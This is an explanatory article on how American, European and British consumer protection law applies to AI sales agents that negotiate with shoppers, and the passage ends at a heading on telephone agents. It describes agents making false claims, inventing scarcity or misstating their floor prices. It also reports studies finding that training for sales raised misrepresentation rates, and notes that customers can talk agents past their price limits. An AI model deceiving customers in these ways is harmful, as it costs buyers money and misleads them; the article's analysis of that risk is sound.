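# How consumer protection law applies to AI agents that negotiate and sell to customers

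## AI sales agents and the laws that govern selling to consumers

An AI sales agent is software that converses with customers on a seller's behalf and can recommend products, make offers, negotiate prices or close sales. Consumer protection law governs how businesses may treat people who buy for private use, including what sellers must disclose, which claims they may not make and how much pressure they may apply. Most of its rules are older than the AI systems they now apply to, and some are older than the web. Legislators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom wrote them for selling in general, and none of the three has exempted AI.

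In the fifteenth century, merchants went to English courts over undelivered wool and spoiled wine. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (Dickinson, 2025) finds that the law has required the same things ever since: sellers must deal honestly, and buyers must look after their own interests. In Dickinson's account, digital tools have mainly changed costs. A dishonest seller can now reach one more victim for the price of one more targeted advert. AI sales agents reduce costs further for honest and dishonest sellers alike, because they also automate the haggling and the answers to objections that used to need a salaried person.

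Shoppers already encounter AI sales agents on retail websites. Walmart has one, and according to PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026), smaller merchants can now get something similar from a supplier. Retailers want to keep conversations with shoppers on their own sites now that many people ask general chatbots their shopping questions.

### How a sales agent works

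A sales agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a reply one fragment at a time. The model alone has no information about a shop's current stock, prices or customers. The surrounding software supplies that information in the text it assembles for the model each time the customer writes.

Suppose a retailer pays $700 for a washing machine and lists it at $950. A customer opens the chat window and asks whether the price is negotiable. Before the model replies, the software collects the seller's standing instructions (be friendly, recommend only machines in stock, offer free delivery before any discount), the product data and the conversation so far. It adds customer data, which is whatever the retailer holds about this person and here includes a search the customer has just made for emergency repairs. It also adds the agent's floor price, the lowest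 price the seller has authorised the agent to accept, which is $720.

The model turns all this into a reply or a request to another program, for example to apply a $40 discount or create the order. The software carries out the request and shows the customer the result. The cycle starts again with the next message.

A retailer can put the floor price in the agent's instructions or in the checkout program. If the $720 limit is only in the instructions, the agent will usually keep to it, but a persistent customer may talk it down to $650 or get it to reveal the limit. Building the limit into the checkout program protects the margin, because the program rejects any order under $720. However, the agent can still promise a customer $650 in the chat, and the checkout will then refuse the order.

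What the agent says also depends on how the seller measures success, though that measure may never appear in the conversation. The seller might score conversations by the number of sales or the margin on them. Whoever maintains the agent can then test different instructions on live customers and keep the version that scores best, or train the model further on the conversations that scored well. As a result, the agent may bring up the customer's broken machine because versions that did so scored higher, even if nobody at the retailer decided that it should.

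The washing-machine retailer scores its agent on margin, so a sale at the list price earns $250 and a sale at the floor price earns $20. The average margin the retailer can expect from an offer is

(price − $700) × the chance that the customer buys at that price.

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a washing machine costs the retailer $700 and has a list price of $950. A customer who is only browsing might buy it at $950 one time in five and at $800 three times in five, so the average profit is $50 at the list price and $60 at the discount. A customer whose machine has broken might buy at $950 four times in five and at $800 nineteen times in twenty, so the average profit is $200 at the list price and only $95 at the discount. An agent tuned for margin will therefore tend to give the browser a discount and refuse one to the customer with the broken machine. If the retailer scored it on the number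 of sales instead, it would tend to offer both of them $720. The exact figures don't matter much. The less a customer's decision depends on price, the less the seller gains by offering a discount, and a search for emergency repairs is good evidence that this customer's decision depends little on price.

So far the agent has told the customer nothing false, and a retailer may ordinarily list a machine at $950 while being willing to sell it for less. The legal position can change because of details the retailer may barely have thought about. For example, the agent might invent another buyer, or say that $850 is its lowest price when it could go lower. It might repeatedly remind the customer how long a repair would take, or let the customer believe that a human employee is doing their best for them.

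### The companies behind the chat window

Up to three companies shape a sales agent's reply, although the customer sees only one name on the screen. The model developer trained the language model. The vendor built the sales agent on top of it, and often supplies default instructions and runs the tests. The seller, here the retailer, uses the agent to sell its goods, and normally decides the list price, the floor price, the customer data and the score. One company can hold more than one of these roles. For example, a large retailer may build its own agent on another company's model. A small shop may instead use a vendor's product and change little except the logo.

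In EU and UK consumer law, the seller is a "trader". Under the EU's AI Act, a business that uses an AI system is its "deployer", and a company that develops one and markets it under its own name is a "provider". The word "agent" can mislead, because in law it traditionally means a person with power to act for someone else. Software is not a person, so lawyers need another legal basis for treating its statements as the seller's. The customer may also use software, called a buyer's agent, to search, negotiate or buy on the customer's instructions.

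### United States

The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Deception, roughly, means misleading a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the decision, and unfairness means causing substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5, and consumers cannot sue under it themselves. The US Code's *Unfair methods of competition unlawful; prevention by Commission* (2019) exempts certain types of business from FTC enforcement, including banks, federal credit unions and airlines, which answer to other regulators. No exemption depends on the technology a seller uses, so the FTC has authority over a washing-machine retailer's chatbot but not an airline's.

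States have their own statutes on unfair and deceptive practices. State attorneys general enforce them, and in most states consumers can sue too. Dickinson argues that most of the deterrence in consumer markets comes from sellers' concern for their reputation and the threat of private lawsuits, and that public enforcement supplements these when buyers lack information or suing costs too much. Both problems seem to apply to sales agents. A customer who pays $950 when the agent would have taken $800 has perhaps $150 to sue over and can't see what the agent offered anyone else. Public enforcement therefore probably matters more here than in Dickinson's general account.

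In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its investigations and past orders for theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes a "dual approach" since then, in which the agency brings fewer cases over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about those products. In DiResta's examples of continued enforcement, the FTC objected to the marketing of AI, or of something passed off as AI. The one other case concerns Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews, and the FTC set aside its earlier order in that case in December 2025. None of these cases was about what a seller's AI told a customer, so they are only an indirect guide to how the agency would treat a chatbot that misstates a warranty.

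At a Reuters event in September 2026, FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson took the position that consumer protection law already applies to companies' autonomous agents and that it is too early for new laws, Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*.

### European Union

The nearest EU counterpart to Section 5 is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, or UCPD. A directive requires member states to pass their own laws, so the UCPD operates through 27 national versions. France and Italy rely heavily on public authorities to enforce it, while in Germany consumer associations and competitors bring most of the cases in the civil courts. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the UCPD as a general safety net. The UCPD covers misleading and aggressive practices before, during and after a sale by any trader that targets consumers in the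 EU, including traders established elsewhere. An American retailer that markets washing machines to customers in Ireland, for example, has to comply with it.

National authorities also enforce the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, which sets out what a consumer must be told before the contract, such as the total price and who the seller is, and gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most purchases made at a distance. If a sales agent takes the order inside the chat instead of sending the customer to a checkout page, the chat may be the only place where the customer could read any of this.

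The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, attaches duties to AI systems according to their risk. The heaviest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as pricing life and health insurance. A shop's sales agent is normally not on that list, so it is mainly subject to a duty of disclosure and a ban on certain harmful forms of manipulation. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act, and the Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*, so older copies of the Act may be out of date.

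Article 2(9) of the AI Act expressly leaves EU consumer protection law in place. A retailer whose agent meets every duty in the AI Act can therefore still break the UCPD if the agent makes one false statement about a warranty. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, describes the AI Act and the EU's other recent digital laws as deliberately narrow, with each covering particular technologies, actors or market segments.

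### United Kingdom

British law on unfair selling grew out of the UCPD. The UK kept its national version after Brexit, then replaced it with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act's consumer provisions came into force in April 2025, according to Lewis Silkin's *The consumer law revolution continues in the EU* (2025). Its rules on misleading and aggressive practices remain close to the European ones, but enforcement changed more. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide for itself that a business has broken consumer law and fine it, where previously it had to go to court. Local Trading Standards services also enforce the Act.

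The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that the same rules apply whether a customer deals with a person or an AI agent. It also reminds businesses of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which covers faulty goods, and 2013 regulations that cover customers who change their minds. An agent that sells goods will eventually get questions about both faults and cancellations.

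### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the UCPD. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must agree on a text before it can become law. Neither had taken a position when EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) appeared, the day after the proposal was published.

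The proposal grew out of the "Fitness Check", a review of consumer law that the European Commission published in 2024. The reviewers concluded that the UCPD and two related directives were still necessary, but found gaps and legal uncertainty. The Commission now observes that the UCPD dates from a time before influencer marketing, personalisation and in-app purchases. The old rules can still apply, since a general ban on misleading consumers covers a chatbot well enough, but they give sellers and judges little help with practices that nobody had in mind in 2005.

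If legislators adopt it, the Act would turn the UCPD's rules into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state without national legislation. The official reason is uniformity, since one text would replace 27 national ones. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, enforcement is the more important reason. The Commission wants to investigate and punish some cross-border infringements itself, and it can do so only under rules that apply directly.

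The Act would also add a chapter headed "digital fairness", with nearly twenty new and fairly specific obligations on matters including dark patterns (designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make), personalisation and pricing. The chapter has drawn so much attention that the Act's name is now misleading about the rest. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal covers commercial practices offline as well as online, and that "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" would have been the accurate title. Writing on the day of publication, they left open whether it would protect consumers well when they deal with AI agents and personalised prices. Dolejš explains in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the rules would bind every trader that targets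 EU consumers, large or small, and that size would count only when an authority sets the penalty.

The new rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short, given how many websites would need a redesign. It is unclear when the Act would enter into force. In 2025 Goodwin thought this could happen by late 2027, but that looks optimistic. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, took about 23 months from proposal to entry into force, and the AI Act took more than three years. If the new Act moved as fast as the Digital Services Act, sellers would have to comply from about the autumn of 2029.

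The UCPD remains the law until then. Much of what courts and authorities have worked out about it should stay useful afterwards, because the European Commission has carried over its general clause, rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and list of banned practices.

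## When an agent's sales talk is deceptive

The risky things a sales agent tells customers include plain falsehoods, vague claims, statements that are true but incomplete, and falsehoods that salespeople have traditionally treated as acceptable. American, European and British law all judge such statements mainly by how customers are likely to understand them, and much less by what the seller meant.

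### The legal tests

The FTC (1983) explained how it applies Section 5 to deception in a policy statement addressed to Congress. It looks for three elements:

- a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer;
- a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- materiality, which means that the representation, omission or practice is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct.

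Two commissioners dissented, but the policy has lasted. An appeals court cited it with approval in *Kraft v. FTC* in 1992, according to Lesley Fair's outline for the New York Intellectual Property Law Association. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) gives the same three elements for the law today.

The test is whether a claim is likely to mislead, so the FTC does not have to find a customer who was actually misled. It considers the impression the whole conversation leaves, so a correct sentence near the end does not necessarily make up for a false one at the start. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough, even if most people would read the claim differently. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. However, sellers are not liable for outlandish misreadings. In the FTC's example,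 a bakery may sell "Danish pastry" made in America, even though a few people might think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

Materiality is rarely hard to show when an agent makes an express claim, because the FTC presumes that such claims are material. It generally presumes the same of claims about cost, safety or a product's central characteristics. The seller can try to rebut the presumption with evidence.

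Article 6 of the EU's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) covers misleading actions. A practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if it is likely to deceive the average consumer even though the information is factually correct. It must also be likely to lead the consumer to a decision about the purchase that they would not otherwise have made. The deception must concern something on a long list that includes the product's characteristics and availability, the price and how the trader calculates it, and the nature of the sales process.

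Under Article 7, which covers misleading omissions, a trader must not leave out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or provide it unclearly or too late. Once the agent has described a product and named a price at which the customer can buy it, some information automatically counts as material, including taxes, delivery charges and any right to withdraw from the contract. Courts allow for media with limited space or time, but a chat window doesn't qualify because the agent can always write more. Failing to disclose that the seller is an AI agent may also be a misleading omission, and more specific rules deal with it too.

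The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A judge may decide how such a person would typically react without commissioning a survey, since, according to the directive's preamble, the test is not a statistical one.

The official guidance *Unfair commercial practices* explains that, in the UK, section 226 of the 2024 Act covers misleading information and section 227 covers misleading omissions. The Act also bans 32 practices outright, according to Business Companion, a guide for traders.

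### Why intent rarely matters

The FTC's three elements of deception do not include intent to deceive. In the EU, Article 11 of the UCPD allows courts and authorities to stop an unfair practice without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss. The European Commission took the same position on dark patterns in its 2021 guidance on the directive, according to the law firm Wiggin (2022).

This matters for AI agents because they can make false statements that nobody intended. Suppose the washing-machine agent tells a customer that a machine has a steam programme when it has none. The language model produced the sentence, the vendor never saw it, and the retailer had asked only for a friendly tone and accurate recommendations. If the law required intent to deceive, a business could avoid responsibility by having software talk to its customers.

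Common-law fraud comes closer than the consumer protection statutes to requiring an intent to mislead. Dickinson describes traditional law as giving buyers a claim against a seller who intentionally misled them. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general-purpose law, especially judge-made common law, can already deal with AI because "Fraud is still fraud". For agents that make things up, this argument works much better for the statutes than for common-law fraud, where the lack of intent could defeat the claim.

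The seller's intention still matters in a few cases. The FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it, and that a claim is material if the seller knew or should have known it was false. A few of the EU's banned practices also depend on the trader's purpose. For example, number 18 on the UCPD's list covers inaccurate information about market conditions only if the trader gives it intending to make the consumer buy on worse terms than normal. An authority might find evidence of that intention in the agent's instructions, or in test results that the retailer saw and acted on, but it would usually be easier to rely on Article 6.

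For a retailer, checking what the agent says is therefore much more useful than having good intentions. According to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), the CMA's guidance recommends testing agents, having people review them regularly and correcting prompts or workflows quickly when something goes wrong. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding. Following it should reduce the number of false statements an agent makes, but any that remain are still false.

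### Five statements by the washing-machine agent

Suppose that the customer with the broken machine is asking the retailer's agent about the $950 model.

The easiest case is the agent's claim that the machine "has a steam programme that removes allergens", when it has no such programme. This is deceptive in all three jurisdictions because the claim is express, it concerns what the product does, and someone might well buy the machine because of it.

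An agent may invent a feature that the product turns out to have. The FTC treats an objective claim as implying that the seller has a reasonable basis for it, so a claim made without one is deceptive even if it is true. Article 12 of the UCPD instead lets a court demand evidence that a factual claim is accurate, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. If an agent invented a steam programme and the European retailer later found it in the manual, the retailer would probably be safe.

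When an agent tells a customer "It's a fantastic machine, you'll love it," lawyers call this puffery, an obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers do not take seriously. The FTC generally doesn't pursue puffery, and the UCPD also allows for exaggerated advertising. But context can turn a boast into a factual claim. The FTC refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery in advertisements for a television antenna, because the phrase supported other grossly exaggerated claims. In a chat, the customer's question can similarly change how a boast is understood. "Fantastically quiet" is a boast on a product page, but it sounds like a factual answer when the customer has just asked whether the machine will wake a baby.

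The FTC can also act against a statement of opinion if the speaker does not honestly hold it, or if it misrepresents the speaker's qualifications or the basis for the opinion. An agent that writes "I've tried them all and this is my favourite" implies experience that software does not have, and a customer could easily give that claim weight.

Environmental claims need more care in the EU, where amendments to the UCPD on sustainable consumption have applied since 27 September 2026, according to the European Commission. The amendments restrict generic claims, such as "eco-friendly", that a trader cannot back up with recognised environmental performance.

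A sales agent can deceive a customer with a correct price comparison. Suppose it offers a machine for $950 and says, "We're $70 cheaper than the shop down the road." The shop charges $1,020 for the same machine, but that price includes delivery, for which the agent's retailer charges an extra $110. A customer who accepts the agent's offer will pay $1,060, which is $40 more than the shop charges. Article 6 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive expressly covers practices that deceive even though the information is correct. In the US, the deception would lie in the omission, because the comparison creates a belief about the total cost that the agent needed to correct. In the UK, the CMA's guidance tells businesses that agents running marketing campaigns must give accurate prices that include all unavoidable charges, according to Lewis Silkin.

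If an agent says that only two machines are left when the stock system shows forty, it makes a false claim about availability, and a customer who needs a machine by the weekend has reason to act on it. The claim can also be false without the agent inventing anything. The agent may rely on last night's stock figures, or count only the two machines in the nearest warehouse when another thirty-eight are a day's drive away. The customer believes the same thing in each case, even if the retailer acted in good faith.

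Sellers used false scarcity before they had chatbots. Dickinson describes websites that learn what a shopper wants and advertise a fake limited-time sale for that item, sometimes with a fake countdown or stock counter. European law deals more directly with fake deadlines than with fake stock levels. Number 7 on the UCPD's list bans false statements that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time, when the trader makes them to get an immediate decision. "You can have it for $850, but only for the next ten minutes" fits that description if the same offer will be there tomorrow, so an authority need not assess its effect on the average consumer. "Only two left" doesn't mention time, so it fits better under Article 6, which does require assessing that effect.

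An agent with a floor price of $720 tells a customer, "$850 is the lowest I can go." The statement is false, specific and about price, and a customer who believes it will probably stop bargaining. A customer who pays $850 when the agent would have agreed to $780 loses $70.

The retailer has no general duty to reveal its floor price. The FTC does not consider every omission deceptive, even when the missing information would help consumers. Article 7 does not require an offer to include the seller's private limit. The agent can therefore write "I can offer you $850" or decline to discuss its limit. The case is less clear if the chat agent cannot go below $850 but the retailer's telephone staff can. "The lowest I can go" is then literally true, but many customers would take "I" to mean the retailer.

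### The case that bargaining talk misleads nobody

Many people would hesitate to call the $850 statement deceptive, since sellers have made similar ones for as long as there have been markets. A retailer could turn that hesitation into an argument:

1. A statement is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead a reasonable or average consumer.
2. When people bargain, both sides routinely misstate how far they will go.
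3. Reasonable consumers know this, so they hear "$850 is the lowest I can go" as an offer of $850 and not as information about the shop's limit.
4. A statement that consumers do not believe cannot mislead them.
5. The $850 statement is therefore not deceptive, although it is false.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) accepts the common advertising practice of making statements that are not meant to be taken literally, and the FTC does not protect consumers from misunderstandings that no reasonable person would share. Similarly, under the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, what a party says it would accept as a settlement is ordinarily not a statement of material fact.

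The first premise is an acceptable summary of the law. The second is true of used cars and market stalls, but much less obviously true of household appliances with a list price on a website. Many customers have never haggled with an appliance shop and may not realise that they are doing so now. Even if most do, the FTC needs to show only that a significant minority reasonably take the statement at face value. The FTC also starts from the words themselves when it assesses express claims, and these words are fairly clear.

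The third premise is even weaker when the speaker is a machine. Customers may expect a salesperson to bluff but a computer to report its programmed limit, and the agent does have such a limit. They might equally come to distrust AI sales agents more than human salespeople. A survey of the retailer's customers would be better evidence than intuition.

The fourth premise leaves out partial belief. A customer may suspect that $850 is not quite the limit, guess that the true figure is about $820 and decide that another $30 isn't worth the effort. The statement has still misled that customer by $100, even though they partly disbelieved it. If the retailer tried several versions of the agent and kept this line because it raised the average margin, the retailer's own test results are also evidence that customers respond to it. The FTC similarly presumes that express claims are material, since businesses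 would have little reason to make claims that consumers ignored.

A retailer might do better to concede that the statement was misleading but argue that a seller's private limit is neither "the price" nor "the manner in which the price is calculated" under Article 6, since the customer knew exactly what the machine would cost. An authority could answer that the statement concerns the nature of the sales process, which Article 6 also lists, and that the UCPD covers decisions about the terms of a purchase as well as whether to buy. The authority's argument seems stronger, but the directive's text does not settle the question.

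On an ordinary retail site, a false floor price is therefore probably deceptive under US law, and probably under the European and British tests too. The answer could differ on a used-car site where everyone expects to haggle. A customer who falsely says "I can't pay more than $800" doesn't change the answer on either site, because these laws regulate traders.

### A message written for one person

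An authority can estimate how a television advertisement's audience will react, but an agent's reply may have only one reader and never appear again. This makes deception harder to prove and raises the question of whose understanding determines whether the reply is deceptive.

Both systems already adjust the test when a seller targets a group. The FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would take the claim, so it would judge claims for a cure marketed to terminally ill people by their effect on an ordinary terminally ill person. It would expect more scepticism from doctors reading a drug advertisement. In a land sales case, the FTC also judged a seller's oral statements in light of the listeners' understanding. Under the UCPD, the test is likewise based on the average member of a targeted group. The directive gives similar protection to an identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable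 because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect on them.

The test can naturally be extended to a single customer by asking how a reasonable person in that customer's position would have understood the message, given the conversation so far. Suppose an agent is selling a machine that is 85 centimetres high. A customer writes that the space under their counter is 82 centimetres high, and the agent replies that the machine "fits under most counters". That would be harmless on a product page, since most counters have room for the machine. But it is misleading as a reply to this customer, because a reasonable person would take it to mean that the machine will fit under their counter.

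A fact can also be material because it matters to one particular customer. In a footnote, the FTC cites a definition from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. Under that definition, a fact is material if a reasonable person would consider it important, or if the speaker knows that the recipient is likely to, even for sentimental reasons. If a customer tells the agent that the new machine must come from the same factory as their late mother's, an invented answer about the factory is material even if nobody else would care.

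The customer still has to be reasonable, and the retailer is not responsible for every private misunderstanding. But a customer may reveal a misunderstanding in the chat. If delivery costs extra and the customer writes "great, so that includes delivery", an agent that replies "Shall I place the order?" has left the mistake uncorrected. The retailer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the customer's belief.

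It is less clear how narrowly to define the customer's position. An authority could ask how many of a hundred customers with broken washing machines the message would mislead. Or it could limit the group to those who also have two small children and are writing at midnight. Each added detail makes the group more like the real customer and leaves less for the word "reasonable" to exclude. According to Wiggin, the European Commission's guidance calls vulnerability "dynamic and situational", which favours counting at least some of those details. A retailer that used them to write the message would also struggle to argue that the law should ignore them.

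### What a disclaimer can do

Many chat windows carry a disclaimer such as "The assistant may make mistakes". This is true, but it rarely makes a misleading statement acceptable, because the customer still doesn't know which statement is wrong or what the right answer is. Someone who has just read about the steam programme has no more reason to doubt it than the machine's stated height. Nor can the customer check how many machines are in the warehouse or what floor price the retailer has set.

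The FTC warns that pro forma disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message. Listerine's makers stated that the mouthwash did not absolutely prevent colds but then promised fewer colds, and the FTC held that the statement did not correct the false impression. An AI agent's sales chat is closer to the case of Peacock Buick, a car dealer whose contract disclosed that credit life insurance was optional. Some customers ignored that disclosure because of what salespeople had told them. A small disclaimer under a chat window may similarly have little effect on a customer reading confident, detailed answers above it.

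A disclaimer is more likely to work if it addresses the particular claim, appears beside it and comes before the customer decides. "The specification says 85 centimetres, so this won't fit under your counter" fully corrects the false impression. "I don't have reliable information about noise" also helps, because the customer then knows what to check. A general warning might also have some effect when the agent is obviously estimating, such as when it predicts how long a wash will take with a heavy load.

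The FTC has accepted later text as a correction when consumers could not avoid reading it. In a case about a contest advertisement, people had to read the main text to enter, and that text removed any false impression from the headline. A retailer could similarly have the agent display the manufacturer's specification before taking an order. But the FTC also warns that a deceptive first contact may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying, so a correct answer in the chat is more reliable than a correction at checkout. In the EU, Article 7 likewise treats late or unclear information as a possible omission.

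Letting customers return the machine is not a complete defence either. In a case against Sears, the FTC rejected a money-back guarantee as a defence because it did not compensate buyers for the time and cost of returning a large item and finding another. But the FTC does consider a guarantee that the seller honours when deciding whether to bring a case. Whether the retailer must keep a promise that its agent made by mistake is a separate question.

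### What happens when companies train agents to sell

An agent trained to maximize sales may learn to make false claims if they sell better than true ones. Two recent experiments give some idea of how often such training leads to misleading claims.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, a version of Llama and a version of Qwen, to write sales pitches. For each of 1,024 electronic products sold on Amazon, a model read the product description and wrote two pitches, and another language model played 20 customers who chose between them. In one training method, the model learned to imitate the winning pitch. In the other, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. The researchers then tested the models on 1,024 other products and used a separate model to compare each pitch with the product description and flag misrepresentations. Human reviewers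 agreed with that model on 18 of 20 pitches.

| Model | Before training | After imitating winning pitches | After also learning from comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |

The table shows the share of pitches with a misrepresentation. In one example, a pitch for a watch case, the model did not mention the material before training. The model trained on winning pitches wrote of "high-quality materials", and the one that also learned from comments described soft, flexible silicone, which the product description did not mention. The case may have been silicone, but the model had no basis for saying so, and under the FTC's approach, making a claim without a basis is itself a problem. Misrepresentations increased after training even though the models were instructed to remain truthful.

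The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures come from Llama, but from different training methods. The 14% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three or four more pitches in a thousand. It depends heavily on one of the checking model's three passes over the pitches. On the other two, the model flagged the same share, 2.54%, before and after training.

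A second version of the experiment, in which the simulated customers had an age, income and education instead of a biography, provides better evidence. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% after learning from comments, and all three measurements after training were higher than any before it. The average rate rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience. The increase therefore seems fairly reliable in this setting, but its size is uncertain.

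It is less clear that the false claims caused the extra sales. With the first set of customers, Qwen's misrepresentations increased by more than half after it learned to imitate winning pitches, but its success against the untrained version hardly changed. Llama's improvement carried over to people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), human participants preferred the pitches of the version that had learned from comments. However, they were choosing between product descriptions, not bargaining or spending their own money.

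In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested agents on real shoppers. Tannenbaum has a direct commercial interest in the result as founder and chief executive of AISO Boost, which operates Javo, the sales agent tested. Tannenbaum does not claim independent statistical review, study registration or external ethics approval.

The trial ran on 100 websites from May to September 2026 and randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no agent, Javo or an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On 20 of the sites, another group could chat with human staff. Both AI agents used the same interface, the same product data and a shared filter that checked prices, discounts and policy statements before the customer saw them. Javo increased revenue per visitor by 10% compared with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%).

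Auditors then reviewed a random sample of 2,000 conversations from each AI agent, without knowing which seller each conversation came from. They looked for claims that the site's data did not support, and for pressure tactics such as false claims of scarcity, urgency or popularity. Javo made unsupported claims in 0.15% of its messages, compared with 0.56% for the GPT-5.2 agent. The rates for pressure tactics were 0.01% for Javo and 0.05% for the GPT-5.2 agent.

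These rates are low, but Javo sent many messages. A typical conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the agent. Across the 452,000 visitors who used Javo, a rate of 0.15% would mean very roughly 2,700 unsupported claims in five months. The comparison on pressure tactics is much weaker than it looks, because at four agent messages per conversation, the Javo sample contained about 8,000, and 0.01% of that is a single message. The auditors also read 1,000 conversations with human staff, but no error rate for them was published, so it is unclear from the trial whether replacing a salesperson with an agent makes deception more or less common.

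The company trained Javo to prefer replies that had moved customers towards a purchase, which resembles what El and Zou did. It also used 34,000 examples that taught the agent to stay within the site's catalogue and policies. A version trained without those examples scored slightly higher on a benchmark with simulated customers, 7.13 against 7.01 out of 10. But on a separate test of following store policy while helping customers, it completed 58% of tasks, against 73% for the full version. The policy test does not measure honesty directly, but the results suggest that training for sales can make an agent less likely to follow a shop's rules, and that a company can prevent much of this without losing many sales.

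The audit covered only some of the ways an agent can mislead. Its categories included invented facts and false scarcity, but there was no separate category for a true comparison that leaves out the delivery charge. The agents could make only the offers on each site's approved list and could not haggle, so the trial does not show how often an agent with a floor price of $720 would tell a customer that $850 is the lowest it can go.

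## Telling customers they face a machine and whom it serves

A customer chatting with the washing-machine retailer's agent may not know that it is an AI, whom it works for, or that the retailer has set it to favour the machines that earn the most. The agent can leave out all three facts without saying anything false. Under the general rules on omissions, the retailer's silence is a problem if the missing fact is likely to affect the customer's decision. Several legislatures have also written special rules about telling customers that they are dealing with an AI. Whether silence about the other two facts is a problem depends mostly on what customers already assume about shops, and there is little good evidence about that.

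### Whether the customer is talking to an AI

Failing to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI is a material omission in some conversations but not all. Someone who asks whether delivery includes taking away the old appliance probably doesn't care who answers, as long as the answer is correct. Whether the seller is human matters more when the customer bargains or asks for advice. A customer who is told "I've pushed my manager as far as I can" may accept $850 because a salesperson seems to have taken trouble for them. An agent that introduces itself as Emma, who has worked at the shop for six years, also makes a false statement.

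The UK relies on this general approach. The CMA advises businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions, and to consider a label wherever customers might otherwise think a real person is providing the service. It also warns businesses against overstating how much AI a service involves or what the AI can do.

A retailer can't tell in advance which conversations will turn into bargaining, so the simplest course is to label the agent in all of them. Some laws written specifically for chatbots require less.

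| Law | What triggers the duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law of 2018 | Using a bot online with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the conversation and encourage a purchase | Whoever uses the bot |
| Utah's AI law of 2024, as amended in 2025 | The customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with AI | The seller |
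| Maine's chatbot law of 2025 | A reasonable consumer could be misled into thinking they are dealing with a human | The seller |
| Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act | The system is meant to interact directly with people, and it isn't obvious that it is an AI | The provider, usually the vendor |

California's law is narrower than many people suppose. It requires an intention to mislead people about the bot's identity and also a knowing deception about what the bot tells them. A retailer whose agent never mentions being an AI, but describes every machine accurately, probably doesn't break it. A clear and conspicuous disclosure is a complete defence. The law therefore adds little to the general rules on deception, which catch most of the same conduct without proof of intent. (It also covers bots that try to influence votes, where those general rules don't reach.)

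In Utah the duty to disclose depends on the customer asking, and customers are less likely to suspect a convincing agent and ask. The 2025 amendments give sellers a reason to volunteer the information, because they protect a seller from enforcement under the disclosure rules if its agent identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout the conversation. Maine's test is closer to the ordinary law of deception, since it applies whether or not the customer asks and regardless of what the seller intended.

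Other state laws require businesses to disclose different facts. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), a privacy research centre's submission to the FTC, lists laws in New York, Washington State and Colorado among those that require businesses to disclose how they use AI in a decision, or that they are showing AI-generated content. A label on the chat window may not satisfy these laws.

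Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design agents so that customers learn, clearly and no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but appear to have left this date unchanged. The duty does not apply where the use of AI is obvious, which is judged by the same benchmark as the average consumer test. Many shoppers now expect software in a chat window, but a retailer could hardly rely on this exception if its agent is called Emma, has a photograph and pauses as if typing.

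Article 50(1) applies to providers, so a retailer that buys an agent and switches off the vendor's notice may not breach that paragraph. The retailer would still have to justify the omission under the UCPD. A retailer that builds its own agent and runs it under its own name is the provider, so Article 50(1) applies to it directly.

### When the agent telephones

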